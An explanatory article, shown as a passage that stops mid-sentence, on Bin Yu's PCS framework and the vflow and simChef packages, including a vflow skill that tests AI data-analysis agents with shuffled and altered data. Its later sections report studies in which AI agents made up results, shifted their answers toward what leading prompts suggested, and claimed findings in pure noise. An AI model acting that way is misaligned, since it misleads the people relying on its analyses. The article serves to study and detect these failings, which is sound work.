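# vflow and simChef: Software from Bin Yu's Group for Stability Analysis and Simulation Studies

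## The PCS framework and the problem the two packages address

vflow, in full VeridicalFlow, is a package for the Python programming language that reruns a data analysis under many reasonable alternative choices and reports how much the results change. simChef is a package for the R programming language that builds, runs and documents simulation studies, in which researchers try out statistical methods on artificial data. Both come from the group of Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. Both put into code the group's principles for data analysis, known as the PCS framework (predictability, computability, stability).

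*VeridicalFlow* introduced vflow in the Journal of Open Source Software on 12 January 2022. James Duncan, Rush Kapoor, Abhineet Agarwal, Chandan Singh and Yu wrote the paper. *simChef* introduced the R package simChef in the same journal on 28 March 2024. Duncan and Yu wrote that paper with Tiffany Tang, Corrine Elliott and Philippe Boileau.

vflow tests analyses of real data, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the user can only check whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the analysis. simChef tests methods on data that the researcher simulates using a chosen rule, called a data-generating process (DGP). Because the researcher knows the true structure of the simulated data, they can check whether a method recovers it.

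### Predictability, computability and stability

Yu and Karl Kumbier set out the framework in 2020. In *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, Rewolinski and Yu (2025) describe it as a response to the replication crisis of the early 2010s, when researchers at Amgen and Bayer could replicate only 11–25% of major findings in pre-clinical cancer research. In *Veridical data science*, Yu and Kumbier attribute part of the problem to choices that analysts make but do not report. They call the three principles minimum requirements for veridical (truthful) data science.

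To illustrate each principle, suppose an analyst has records of recent house sales in one city and wants to know how much an extra bedroom adds to the price. Some records lack the house's size, and a few give the month of sale as "13".

Predictability is a check against reality. The analyst fits a model to some of the sales and uses it to predict the prices of the rest. If the predictions are poor, there is little reason to trust the model's estimate of what a bedroom is worth. Good predictions for held-out sales from the same city and year only show that the model works for that city and year, so the analyst needs data from elsewhere to find out whether it works there too. Some analyses, such as a search for natural groups in the data, have no outcome to predict. In those cases, the analyst can compare the result with what experts already know, or look for the same groups in held-out data.

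Computability means that the analysis must be feasible with the available computers. Yu and Kumbier use the word mainly for how efficient algorithms are and how well they scale. They also value simulations modelled on real data for showing how a method behaves when the truth is known. Rewolinski and Yu explicitly include such simulations in computability and cite simChef as a guide to them.

Stability means that the conclusion should hold when the analyst makes different but equally defensible choices. The analyst in the example might fill in missing sizes with the mean and then with the median, treat the impossible dates in two ways, and try a second type of model. If a bedroom adds about $20,000 each time, the estimate does not depend on those choices. But if it adds $20,000 under one treatment and almost nothing under another, the $20,000 figure reflects the treatment as much as the housing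 market.

### Judgment calls, perturbations and the bootstrap

A judgment call is a choice an analyst makes where other choices would also be reasonable. The *Data Preparation* chapter of *Veridical Data Science* (2024), a textbook by Yu and Rebecca Barter, discusses the example of dates with an impossible month. One analyst might mark such dates as missing and another might set them to 1 January. Each option gives a slightly different clean dataset, and possibly a different conclusion. Yu and Barter regard judgment calls as unavoidable and advise analysts to record the alternatives as well as the option they chose.

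A perturbation is a deliberate, reasonable change to the data, a processing step or a model, made to see whether the result holds. The most familiar one in statistics is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws rows at random with replacement from the original dataset, usually until the new dataset is the same size. Some rows appear more than once and others not at all. Recomputing the result on many such datasets gives an idea of how much it might have varied with a different random sample of houses, provided the rows are roughly independent and come from the same source.

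The bootstrap cannot show how results depend on decisions the analyst made before resampling. If the analyst changed every impossible date to 1 January when cleaning the data, those dates remain 1 January in every bootstrap sample. The stability principle is meant to close this gap.

Yu and Kumbier give the idea a precise form. The analyst first names a stability target, written T(*D*, λ): the result of interest, computed from data *D* with model or algorithm λ. It might be the estimated value of a bedroom, or the list of features that a model selects. The analyst then chooses a set 𝒟 of perturbed datasets and a set Λ of alternative models, and computes the target for every pairing:

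{T(*D*, λ) : *D* ∈ 𝒟, λ ∈ Λ}

A stability metric summarizes this collection for a report, for example as the share of runs in which a model selects a given feature.

Before summarizing the results, the analyst checks predictability by keeping only the models whose prediction error ℓ is below a threshold τ, and computes the target for those models. Without this screening, a model that predicts poorly could make a sound result look unstable. If the target is a single number, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the remaining values could then form what Yu and Kumbier call a perturbation interval. With one method and the bootstrap as the only perturbation, this is an ordinary bootstrap confidence interval. Adding other cleaning choices and models usually captures more of the real uncertainty.

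The analyst chooses the perturbations too, so the test of judgment calls rests on further judgment calls. Yu and Kumbier accept this but reply that conventional statistics has the same weakness, since a confidence interval depends on a probability model that someone chose, often without justifying it. That reply is fair, but the framework still depends on the analyst's good sense, because a narrow list of perturbations will make almost any result look stable. Yu and Kumbier therefore want the analyst to argue for each perturbation in writing and experts in the field to review the argument.

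The paper also reports tests of the inference procedure on artificial data from six generative models, with 250 observations each. The procedure compared favourably with two standard approaches at telling relevant features from irrelevant ones. Its developers ran these simulations themselves, and the paper calls for other researchers to vet the framework in practice.

### What PCS documentation records

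PCS documentation is a written record of the choices made in an analysis and the reasons for them, kept with the code and results. Yu and Kumbier propose a notebook, a file that mixes text, code and charts, with six parts:

- the real-world question, and how a model or analysis could answer it;
- how the data came about, where they are stored and why they are relevant;
- the cleaning and preprocessing steps, with a justification for each and a look at whether other methods would change the result;
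- any exploratory work that influenced later decisions;
- the modelling, including the perturbations and the case for them;
- what the results mean for the original question.

In the house-price notebook, the analyst would use the third part to record the dates with a month of "13", the decision to mark them as missing, and the alternative of using 1 January.

A record like this lets a reader see how the analyst reached a conclusion but, as Yu and Barter point out in the *Conclusion* of *Veridical Data Science*, not what the conclusion would have been under the other option. Somebody has to run the other option to find that out. Yu and Barter also concede that analysts, themselves included, make many choices without noticing them, and no notebook will list those choices.

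### Evidence that judgment calls matter

Rewolinski and Yu show how much these choices matter in practice with a case study from a graduate statistics course that Yu taught at Berkeley in spring 2025. The 57 students had to clean a public dataset on children with head injuries, covering more than 43,000 patients and 125 variables, and then develop a rule for deciding which children should have a CT scan. A scan can reveal a dangerous brain injury but exposes the child to radiation, so a good rule misses very few injuries without sending every child for a scan.

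All the students had the same documentation and instructions, including advice from a paediatric emergency doctor. They still had many decisions to make, such as how to handle blank entries and patients whose total score on a standard coma scale did not match the sum of its three parts. Of the 57 students, 19 allowed the use of their cleaned datasets, which differed widely. Some students kept less than 20% of the variables, and others dropped nearly a third of the patients.

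Rewolinski and Yu then applied the same published clinical rule to all 19 datasets. The rule recommends a scan when a child shows any of a few warning signs, and every student had kept the variables it needs. The false negative rate, normally the share of injured children for whom a rule does not recommend a scan, ranged from 0.05% in one student's data to 0.38% in another's, a more than sevenfold difference. Since the rule was the same, the difference came from how the students had cleaned the data, through which patients they kept and what values they substituted for doubtful entries.

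The printed percentages seem too small. Under the usual definition, a rate of 0.05% would mean at least 2,000 injured children, even if only one case was missed. Rewolinski and Yu mention that only about 5% of CT scans find injuries, so that many injured children is unlikely among 43,000. The figures may be proportions, equivalent to 5% to 38%, or may use a different denominator. The study's main purpose is to compare spreads, and that comparison does not depend on the units.

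For that comparison, Rewolinski and Yu drew 100 bootstrap samples from each student's dataset and applied the same rule to each sample. The variation between students was of the same order of magnitude as the variation from resampling. The variance between students was greater than the variance within any of the 19 sets of bootstrap results, partly because a few students had extreme values.

In a second test, Rewolinski and Yu fitted a separate logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 70% of each student's dataset and scored it on the remaining 30%. The model recommended a scan when the estimated chance of a serious injury was above 1 in 313, which is an estimate of the lifetime risk of cancer from one childhood head scan. Four of the datasets needed further cleaning first because logistic regression cannot handle missing values. This time they measured spread with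 the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, which is less affected by a few students with extreme results. The range across students was larger than the range from bootstrapping, which reflects chance variation in the sample, in 14 of the 19 datasets.

An analyst who had bootstrapped only one of these datasets would therefore have reported too little uncertainty. The finding may not generalize, because the 19 were volunteers from a single class working on a single dataset, and the students who agreed to share may not be typical of the rest. Students may also make choices that an experienced analyst would reject, so some of the spread may reflect mistakes rather than reasonable disagreement. The paper does not mention vflow, so the study is evidence of the problem but not of the package's ability to deal with it.

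*Veridical Data Science* describes a 2022 study from outside Yu's group, in which Nate Breznau and colleagues had 73 research teams use the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' answers ranged from large negative to large positive effects. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, in earlier biomedical applications of PCS, changing the judgment calls could move results about as much as bootstrapping did.

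### Why analysts skip the checks

Yu and Kumbier wrote in 2020 that checks of stability across a whole analysis were "seldom carried out in practice". Much of the reason is that the number of versions to run is the product of the number of options at each step, so it grows quickly. The worked example in the vflow paper by Duncan and colleagues is modest, but its 100 bootstrap samples, three ways of filling in missing values and four settings of one type of model require 1,200 fitted models. If each took a minute to fit, the job would take 20 hours on a single processor. One more decision with three options would increase that to 60 hours.

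Each of the 1,200 results also needs a label identifying the sample, filling-in method and settings that produced it, and a mistake in the labels can go unnoticed. Held-out data have to go through the same preprocessing as the data used to fit the model, or the reality check compares unlike things. An analyst can manage this with nested loops and careful file names. Yu and Barter suggest writing the cleaning code as a function with the judgment calls as its arguments, which is a good first step, but somebody still has to call the function for every combination, keep the outputs apart and repeat the work when a step changes.

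Duncan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing software offered very little support for this kind of analysis. vflow lets the user replace a single step with a named set of alternatives (a Vset), then runs and tracks the combinations. It can also spread the work over several processors and cache finished results so they don't have to be recomputed.

Simulation studies have much the same problem. A researcher comparing several methods has to write the code for each DGP, draw data from it repeatedly, run every method on every draw, and then summarise, plot and write up the results. Duncan and colleagues describe these tasks as repetitive and error-prone, and note that code written for one study is often hard to reuse in the next. The researcher also has to make judgment calls about which DGPs to include, which rival methods to compare and how to score them. simChef automates most of the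 repetitive work but leaves those choices to the researcher.

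## How vflow runs alternative analyses and measures stability

A typical analysis program runs a series of functions that clean the data, fit a model and score the model's predictions. A Vset replaces one of these functions with a set of alternatives, and vflow tracks the combinations by labelling each result with the choices that produced it.

### Vsets and labels

The user first passes the data to a function called `init_args`. The source code in the package's online documentation, Yu Group's *vflow*, shows that `init_args` puts each dataset in a Python dictionary, which stores values under labels. At this stage each dictionary holds one dataset, under a label such as "X_train" for the training features.

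The user then creates a Vset for each step that involves a judgment call. A Vset has a name and a list of functions, and the user can give each function a short name too. In the house-price example, a Vset called "impute" might contain one function that fills in missing sizes with the mean and another that uses the median. If the alternatives differ only in a function's settings, the user can list the values to try, and the helper `build_vset` creates every combination.

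vflow applies every function in a Vset to every dataset the user passes to it. It labels each output by adding the function's name to the input's label. For example, one training set and two ways of filling in missing values give two outputs, labelled (X_train, mean) and (X_train, median). If the next Vset contains three models, vflow fits all three to both datasets and stores six fitted models, with labels such as (X_train, median, linear). The label on each final result therefore lists the options used to produce it. Another function turns the results into a table with one row per result and a column for each Vset.

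### Rejecting impossible pairings

Held-out data need the same preparation as the training data, but a program that tried every combination of training and held-out versions would break this rule. If the analyst filled missing values with the mean in one version and the median in another, the program would also train a model on median-filled data and test it on mean-filled data.

The user can prevent this by setting `output_matching=True` for the "impute" Vset. vflow then checks whether both labels include an option from that Vset before it combines two inputs. If the options differ, it skips the pair. If they are the same, it combines the inputs and lists the option once in the new label.

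vflow makes a similar check automatically when one function returns several outputs. A bootstrap function, for example, returns a sample of houses and the prices that go with them. vflow gives the two parts a shared identifier, so it never pairs the houses in one sample with the prices in another.

In the documented code, `output_matching` is off by default. An analyst who forgets to turn it on will get extra results from mismatched data, without a warning. Counting the rows in the results table is a quick way to catch this.

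### The feature-importance example

Duncan and colleagues show the whole process by analyzing the stability of permutation importance, which measures how much a model relies on a feature. To calculate it, the program shuffles the values of one feature, such as the number of bedrooms, among the validation records (data held out for checking models during the analysis) and measures how much worse the predictions become. The models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

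The example varies three steps:

- the training data, with 100 bootstrap samples;
- the treatment of missing values, which the program replaces with the mean, the median or an average from the most similar records (nearest neighbours);
- the random forest, with either 100 or 300 trees and a minimum of either 2 or 10 records before a tree can split a group.

The first two steps produce 300 versions of the training data, and fitting four forests to each accounts for the 1,200 models.

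Another Vset calculates each feature's importance. It receives the 1,200 models and three versions of the validation data, one for each way of filling in missing values. In 2,400 of the 3,600 possible pairings, the model was trained on data whose missing values were filled in differently from those in the validation data. Matching removes these pairings and leaves 1,200 evaluations.

Finally, the function `perturbation_stats` groups the results by filling-in method and forest settings, which gives 12 groups of 100 results. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each feature's importance in each group. The standard deviation within a group mainly shows how much the importance depends on the sample of training data. The differences between group means show the effect of the filling-in method and the forest settings.

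A weakness of the example is that it calls `fit_transform` on the validation data. This refits the filling-in methods to the validation records, so they fill a gap with the validation median instead of the training median. The effect should be small if both datasets are large and similar. But in real use a model may have to handle one new house at a time, and a single record with no size can't provide a median size. Calling `transform` alone would avoid the problem by reusing the methods fitted to the training samples.

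Yu Group's *Feature Importance Stability*, a notebook from November 2022, runs a smaller version with 10 bootstrap samples. It uses artificial data with 1,000 rows and three features, only one of which affects the outcome, and deletes just under a fifth of the feature values. The results table has 120 rows (10 × 3 × 4); without matched pairings, it would have had 360. Fitting the 120 forests took less than nine seconds on four processors.

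The notebook prints statistics for eight of its 12 groups. In all eight, two features have an average importance within 0.03 of zero and the third averages between 1.35 and 1.50, so the forests identify the right feature in each of these groups. Importance here is the drop in R². The drop can exceed 1 because R² is 1 for perfect predictions and can fall below zero.

The size of the importance is less stable. It averages about 1.49 when missing values are filled in with the median and 1.38 with nearest neighbours. That 0.11 gap is similar to the larger standard deviations within groups, which range from 0.05 to 0.13. For a given filling-in method, changing the forest settings moved the average by less than 0.06. The notebook also refits the filling-in methods on the validation data, so the gap reflects changes to both the training and validation data.

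### Screening out poor models

vflow provides `filter_vset_by_metric` for the PCS framework's check on predictions. The user supplies a score for each result and the Vsets to screen, and the function returns copies of those Vsets with only the options that produced the best scores. Duncan and colleagues suggest continuing the analysis on a separate test set afterwards. This matters because options chosen for their validation scores will tend to look better on the validation data than they are.

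`filter_vset_by_metric` keeps a fixed number of top results, one by default, whereas Yu and Kumbier's version of the check drops every model whose error is above a threshold. If all the models predict badly, the function still keeps the best of them, so the analyst has to look at the scores as well as the ranking. It also ranks individual results unless the user sets it to average them first, so a model could be kept because it did well on a single bootstrap sample.

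Duncan and colleagues mention that users can also select combinations by stability. An analyst who then reports only the selected results will overstate how stable the conclusion is.

### Running and recording the combinations

vflow can draw a graph of the steps that led to a result, which helps the user check that the program connected them as intended. With lazy evaluation, it postpones a calculation until a later step needs the output. This saves memory and lets the user inspect the graph before starting a long job.

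vflow can optionally use three existing Python packages. joblib handles caching, and Ray distributes the computation, across several machines if necessary. MLflow logs each run, with the options as parameters and the results as metrics.

### Comparison with scikit-learn's Pipeline

The closest familiar tool is the Pipeline class in scikit-learn, a widely used Python package for machine learning. A Pipeline joins preprocessing steps and a model into one object. Each preprocessing step needs `fit` and `transform` methods, but a Vset also accepts ordinary functions. Duncan and colleagues add that users can reuse a Vset within or across analyses, and that vflow builds its graph as the user connects the steps.

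scikit-learn can also try several options for each step, usually to find the combination that predicts best. vflow users may want that too, but their main purpose is to compare the conclusions from all the acceptable combinations.

With a Pipeline, users can't easily make the refitting mistake in the vflow example, because at prediction time the Pipeline automatically applies the preprocessing it learned from the training data. Users can also combine the two tools, because a Vset accepts any object with a `fit` method, including a complete Pipeline.

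### Version 1.0.0 and the stability report

On 18 June 2026, the open-source software tracker ecosyste.ms still listed 0.1.4 as the latest release of vflow. By 17 November, version 1.0.0 was available on PyPI, the main public Python package index. This release includes a plugin for analyses by AI agents and two changes to ordinary stability analysis.

The first is a seed for resampling, which fixes the random choices so that the same code draws the same bootstrap samples each time. The introductory example for earlier versions had no seed, so two people who ran it would normally have got different results.

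The second is `stability_report`, which summarises the results in one call. PyPI's *vflow* page demonstrates it on artificial data with three bootstrap samples and two models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. The six accuracy results range from 0.80 to 0.92 and average 0.86. The report attributes 76% of their variance to the choice of model. It also counts how often each model has the higher accuracy, and the decision tree does in all three samples.

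PyPI's description does not give the formula for the 76%. The usual way to calculate such a share is to compare the variation between the models' averages with the total variation:

share = Σₘ nₘ(ȳₘ − ȳ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is one result, ȳ is the average of all results, ȳₘ is the average for model *m*, and nₘ is the number of results for that model. The accuracies below are illustrative values chosen to fit the published summary.

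| Model | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.827 |
| Decision tree | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.893 |

The squared distances of the six results from their overall average, 0.86, add up to 0.0088. Replacing each result with its model's average gives 0.0067, which is 76% of that total. Replacing each result with its bootstrap sample's average instead gives 18%. The remaining 6% arises because the gap between the models differs slightly from sample to sample. The 76% matches the published figure, but vflow may use a different formula.

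A share like this does not show whether the variation is large enough to matter. If the accuracies ranged only from 0.860 to 0.861, the choice of model could still account for 76% of the variance. The share also depends on which alternatives the user includes. Adding a very poor model would usually increase the modelling step's share, and a step with no alternatives has no share.

The example is also very small. It uses scikit-learn's default settings, which generate 100 rows and hold out 25 for testing, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.92 amounts to three rows. All six results use the same 25 rows, so the decision tree's three wins are weaker evidence than three wins on separate test sets. A different 25 rows could change the ranking.

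### What agreement between the results can show

If 1,200 versions of an analysis agree, the conclusion does not depend on the choices the analyst varied, but the versions may still share a mistake. For example, if the analyst attached the wrong prices to some houses before calling `init_args`, every version would contain the error.

Agreement also means little if the user chose a narrow set of alternatives. If two ways of filling in missing values give nearly the same numbers, switching between them will seldom change a conclusion. Bootstrapping alone would miss the differences that Rewolinski and Yu found between students' cleaned datasets. Conversely, including an option that no expert would defend can make a sound conclusion look fragile.

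vflow cannot judge whether an alternative is reasonable. A Vset stores the functions and their names, but the reasons for choosing them have to go in the PCS documentation.

### Why the spread is not a calibrated interval

The range of results from vflow need not contain the true value at any set rate, whereas a calibrated 90% prediction interval should contain it about 90% of the time. Suppose every version of the house-price model predicts between $290,000 and $315,000 for a certain type of house. The models agree closely on the typical price, but actual sales could easily fall between $250,000 and $370,000 because buyers and houses differ in ways that the data do not capture.

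PCS prediction perturbation intervals start from a similar spread, the middle range of the predictions from models that passed the predictability check. Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, set out a version that calibrates the result:

1. Fit several candidate algorithms to part of the data and keep those that predict the rest best.
2. Fit the remaining algorithms to many bootstrap samples of the whole dataset.
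3. For each row, collect predictions only from models whose bootstrap sample did not include that row. Find the median *m* and the lower and upper percentiles *l* and *u*.
4. Stretch all the intervals by the same factor γ, chosen so that at least 90% of them contain the known outcome.

The interval for a new case is then:

[*m* − γ(*m* − *l*), *m* + γ(*u* − *m*)]

If the median prediction for a house is $300,000, the percentiles are $290,000 and $315,000, and γ is 4, the interval runs from $260,000 to $360,000. Because γ multiplies the original spread, cases where the models' predictions differ more get wider intervals.

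Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 17 public datasets, and it reached its 90% target on all of them. On average, its intervals were 5% to 20% shorter than those from three established methods. The proof that it reaches the target applies to a modified version that sets aside data for choosing γ. The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

This calibration covers only some of the uncertainty that a vflow user may care about. In the experiments, Agarwal and colleagues kept only the best algorithm for each dataset, so disagreement between algorithms did not affect the intervals. They also used datasets without missing values and left cleaning choices to future work. They note, however, that an earlier version in Yu and Barter's textbook did account for cleaning choices.

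Calibration also requires comparing the intervals with known outcomes, which are available for house prices but not for the true importance of a feature. For a target like feature importance, the fairest way to report vflow's output is to give the range of results and list the perturbations that produced it.

For a simpler check on predictions, vflow can calculate the standard deviation of the predictions for each case, sort the cases from least to most disagreement, and show how accuracy changes along the list. If accuracy falls as disagreement rises, a large standard deviation is at least a useful warning sign. The documented code supports this check only for outcomes with two categories.

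Agarwal and colleagues found on four datasets that the width and coverage of their intervals stabilized after about 100 bootstrap samples. Duncan and colleagues' example uses 100, while the PyPI example uses three, which is enough only to demonstrate the code.

### Adoption and maintenance

vflow has few users for a package that is several years old. In June 2026 ecosyste.ms counted 83 downloads in the previous month and no other packages that depend on it. ecosyste.ms' *vflow* record from October 2025 shows 365 downloads in a month, so the figure varies a lot, and such counts usually include automated downloads. PyPI lists six example notebooks, on subjects that include genomics, brain imaging and the vetting of clinical decision rules.

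Most of vflow's development took place in the first few years. Its public repository dates from January 2021, and by June 2026 nine people had contributed 247 commits (saved changes to the code), 232 of them from three people. Version 1.0.0 followed a gap of more than two years, as ecosyste.ms recorded no changes between February 2024 and June 2026.

Much of the outside scrutiny of vflow came from the two journal reviewers of the 2022 paper, who opened 12 of the 21 issues (bug reports, questions and suggestions) that ecosyste.ms counted in the repository. Few people have had the chance to find errors in the new release. Before relying on the release for an important result, an analyst can pick a few rows from the results table, rerun those combinations without vflow and compare the answers.

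## How vflow tests the answers of AI analysts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, writes and runs code, and acts on the results. Given a dataset and a question, an agent can carry out a whole analysis, including judgment calls such as which rows to drop, which variables to adjust for and which model to fit. The user may see only the final report. If the agent runs again, it may make different choices and reach the opposite conclusion.

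In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured how much AI analysts' answers vary. They gave agents built on four language models the same three datasets, each with one hypothesis and one quantity to estimate, and collected nearly 5,000 analyses. An AI auditor rejected about a third of these as unsound, for reasons such as made-up results. The remaining analyses still gave different answers. For example, on a question about television news and political views, the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive.

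The wording of the prompt also affected how often agents supported the hypothesis. Support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the prompt openly encouraged agents to search for supporting results than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a much smaller effect.

### The veridical-flow skill

The plugin in vflow 1.0.0 is for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It contains a skill, a set of instructions and scripts that the agent loads for a particular task, called veridical-flow. The user supplies a dataset and a yes/no question. The example on the vflow page on PyPI asks whether body mass index affects the progression of diabetes. The skill then works as follows:

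1. The script `prepare.py` creates a separate folder, or workspace, for each run. It may hold the real data, a copy with every column shuffled, or a version with a change that should not affect the answer.
2. An independent analyst agent answers the question in each workspace, while `progress.py` shows the elapsed time and an estimate of the time left.
3. The script `summarize.py` scores the answers. The results show whether "yes" on the real data stands apart from the answers on shuffled data, and whether it holds under the harmless changes.

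The workspaces are blinded, which normally means that the analyst does not know which version of the data it has. The skill saves every run as a folder, so the user can open a surprising analysis, read the code and run it again. Each run is a full analysis that takes time and computing power, so the skill prompts the user for permission before launching more than about 20 runs.

The PyPI description does not give the scoring rule. It links to a full guide, but searches in December 2026 found neither the guide nor a published test of the skill. The closest evidence comes from *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, a paper from April 2026, before the skill was added to the repository. In it, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, including Yu, tried almost the same conditions on OpenAI's Codex agent.

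### What each condition detects

Shuffling rearranges the values in each column separately. In the house-price data, the bedroom counts and prices would keep their averages and ranges, but each house's bedroom count would no longer be paired with its price. Any relationship left in the data is due to chance, so the right answer is "no", and an agent that answers "yes" has mistaken noise for a finding.

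Rewolinski and colleagues traced most such answers to two mistakes. Some agents misread p-values (the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no effect). Others tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. In one run on shuffled data about extramarital affairs, the agent calculated p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 for the effect of having children. These give no evidence of an effect, but the agent still gave a score of 80, where 100 is a strong "yes".

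The other changes leave the values needed to answer the question as they were:

- Unrelated extra columns test whether irrelevant information distracts the agent.
- Anonymised column names, such as "feature1", test whether the agent relies on what its model learned about a subject in training. An agent might "find" that body mass index affects diabetes because its model has seen many texts that link the two.
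- Misleading column names, made by swapping the real ones, test whether the agent checks what the columns contain.
- A leading question, which suggests that the answer is "yes" or "no", tests whether the agent goes along with the user.

Swapping the column names is the most questionable of these tests, because a careful human could also get the answer wrong if the column called "bedrooms" holds the prices and nothing reveals the swap. In a step-by-step comparison, Rewolinski and colleagues found that swapped names tended to disturb the agents' conclusions more than the other changes did.

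Harmless changes alone would be a weak test of an agent. In experiments on biological data reported in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence* (2026), agents gave the same answer 98% of the time after edits such as reordering cells and renaming identifiers, the same rate as when the researchers reran them without edits. When the researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer, agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data could no longer settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the expected answer. Shuffled data can expose answers that don't depend on the evidence, because an agent that answers "yes" from memory will also answer "yes" on the shuffled copies.

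### An invented example with ten runs

Suppose a user asks whether the number of bedrooms affects the sale price, and launches five runs on real data and five on shuffled data. All five runs on real data return "yes", and so does one of the runs on shuffled data.

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the version of the data made no difference. The six "yes" answers can be distributed among the ten runs in 210 ways, and in five of these, every real-data run has a "yes". The one-sided probability is therefore 5/210, or about 0.024, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

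One different answer would have changed the verdict:

| "Yes" on real data | "Yes" on shuffled data | One-sided probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1/252 = 0.004 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5/210 = 0.024 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 10/120 = 0.083 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 26/252 = 0.103 |

Small experiments also miss real differences. If the agent answered "yes" 80% of the time on real data and 20% of the time on shuffled data, five runs of each would give a probability below 0.05 in only about 38% of experiments. Five "yes" answers in a row don't prove that the agent is consistent either, because an agent that says "yes" 55% of the time will give five in a row about once in 20 attempts.

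Trying five harmless changes on both real and shuffled data makes ten combinations, so 20 runs would allow only two of each. That is enough to catch an agent that answers "yes" to everything, but not to tell whether a leading question has shifted the answers slightly.

### Results on eleven datasets

Rewolinski and colleagues ran each combination 20 times on each of 11 datasets from a public benchmark, for 200 runs per dataset. The agent used GPT-5.2-Codex and answered on a scale from 0 (strong "no") to 100 (strong "yes").

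They applied two checks. The "Yes check" uses a bootstrap test of whether the average score on real data is above 50. The "Overlap check" compares the spread of scores on real data, *f*, with the spread on shuffled data, *g*:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of scores are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues required a value below 0.2, a threshold that users can change.

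Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, on class sizes in California schools, passed only the Yes check. Its average score was 55.8, slightly above the 53.5 for a mortgage approvals dataset that passed both. But its overlap was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the mortgage dataset, so the agent's "yes" was harder to distinguish from its answers to noise. For each of the 11 datasets, at least one run on the real data gave a "yes", so a user who ran the agent once could have got a "yes" to any of the questions.

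For eight datasets, 5 to 10 runs of each kind nearly always gave the same verdict as all 100. The school data needed about 50 runs to match the full verdict even half the time. The mortgage verdict did not stabilize until about 100 runs, and even 100 may not have been enough, since the full set had no more to compare against. With two or three runs, the Yes check can be badly misleading, because if all the scores are above 50, every bootstrap sample will be too.

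To test the method against known answers, Rewolinski and colleagues created outcomes in which the features explained none, 1% or 10% of the variation. With no signal, all the datasets failed both checks. As the signal grew, scores generally moved towards "yes", except where the question asked about an effect in the opposite direction.

An agent's confidence estimate does not replace the repeated runs. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between these estimates and the actual results was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

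### What the conditions miss

None of these tests can detect confounding. Houses with more bedrooms are usually larger, and buyers may be paying for the space. The AI analysts could conclude in every run on the real data that bedrooms raise the price, and correctly answer "no" in every run on shuffled data, even if an extra bedroom in a house of the same size added nothing to the price. Shuffling removes the link between size and bedrooms along with all the other links in the data, so it can't show which of the two affects the price.

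Running the agent more times also doesn't add houses to the dataset. If a small sample contains a misleading pattern, every agent that analyses it encounters the same pattern. Five "yes" answers and a low Fisher probability show that the agent responds to that dataset, not that the pattern exists in the wider market. The user still needs an ordinary measure of sampling uncertainty or, better, new data.

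The agents can also make the same errors. The skill runs inside Claude Code, so its analysts will normally use Anthropic's models and may all misunderstand a variable in the same way. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of six models on a single analysis task, recommends using models from at least two providers.

Shuffling every column separately can also make the data look unrealistic, for example by giving a six-bedroom house the floor area of a studio flat. An agent might notice that the data has been altered and answer "no" for that reason alone, which would make the real and shuffled answers look more different than they should. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest looking for control conditions that preserve realistic relationships between the features.

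A count of "yes" answers does not show which judgment calls led to different answers. The saved folders contain that information, but somebody has to extract it, which is hard to automate fully. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from the analyses by Bertran and colleagues did not fit the categories prepared for them.

### Earlier PCS advice on generative AI

In their 2025 workflow paper, Rewolinski and Yu worry mainly that language models present false information as fact. They advise analysts to ask several AI systems the same question, reword it to see whether the answer changes, and check the output against reliable outside sources. They also tell analysts to verify any code a model writes, and suggest using models to draft several versions of the data-cleaning code for later stability checks.

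The skill automates part of the second step by asking a leading version of the question. It also adds the shuffled control, which the 2025 advice lacks. It still leaves the user to use several AI systems and consult outside sources. Outside sources are the best protection against an error that all the agents share.

In *Probing the Stochastic Machine*, Tian Zheng (2026) of Columbia University proposes four exercises that teach students to run such checks themselves. In the simplest, students ask a chatbot for the same joke twice and compare the replies. In another, they collect "random" digits from a model and find that some, such as 7, come up too often. Law students compare a model's readings of a legal text across prompts and ask whether the model is estimating legal meaning at all. Graduate statisticians give a data-analysis tool the same multistep task many times, with changes to the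 prompt or the data. A lesson of the law exercise also applies to vflow, which is that a model can give very stable answers to a different question from the one the user meant. Zheng does not report results from trying the exercises in class.

### VDSAgents

*VDSAgents* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds PCS checks into the analysis itself instead of testing the answers afterwards. Four agents define the problem, clean and explore the data, build models and evaluate them. A fifth, the PCS-Agent, reviews their work and creates alternative versions of the data, for example by filling in missing values in different ways. The system trains models on these versions and keeps the best results. The developers are outside Yu's group, at Xi'an Jiaotong University, the National University of Singapore, the Communication University of China and a Beijing technology company.

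Jiang and colleagues compared VDSAgents with two other automated systems, AutoKaggle and Data Interpreter, on six classification datasets and three with numerical outcomes. They repeated each test until it produced five valid runs. The validity rate is five divided by the number of attempts. The prediction score averages accuracy and three related measures for classification. For numerical outcomes, it is:

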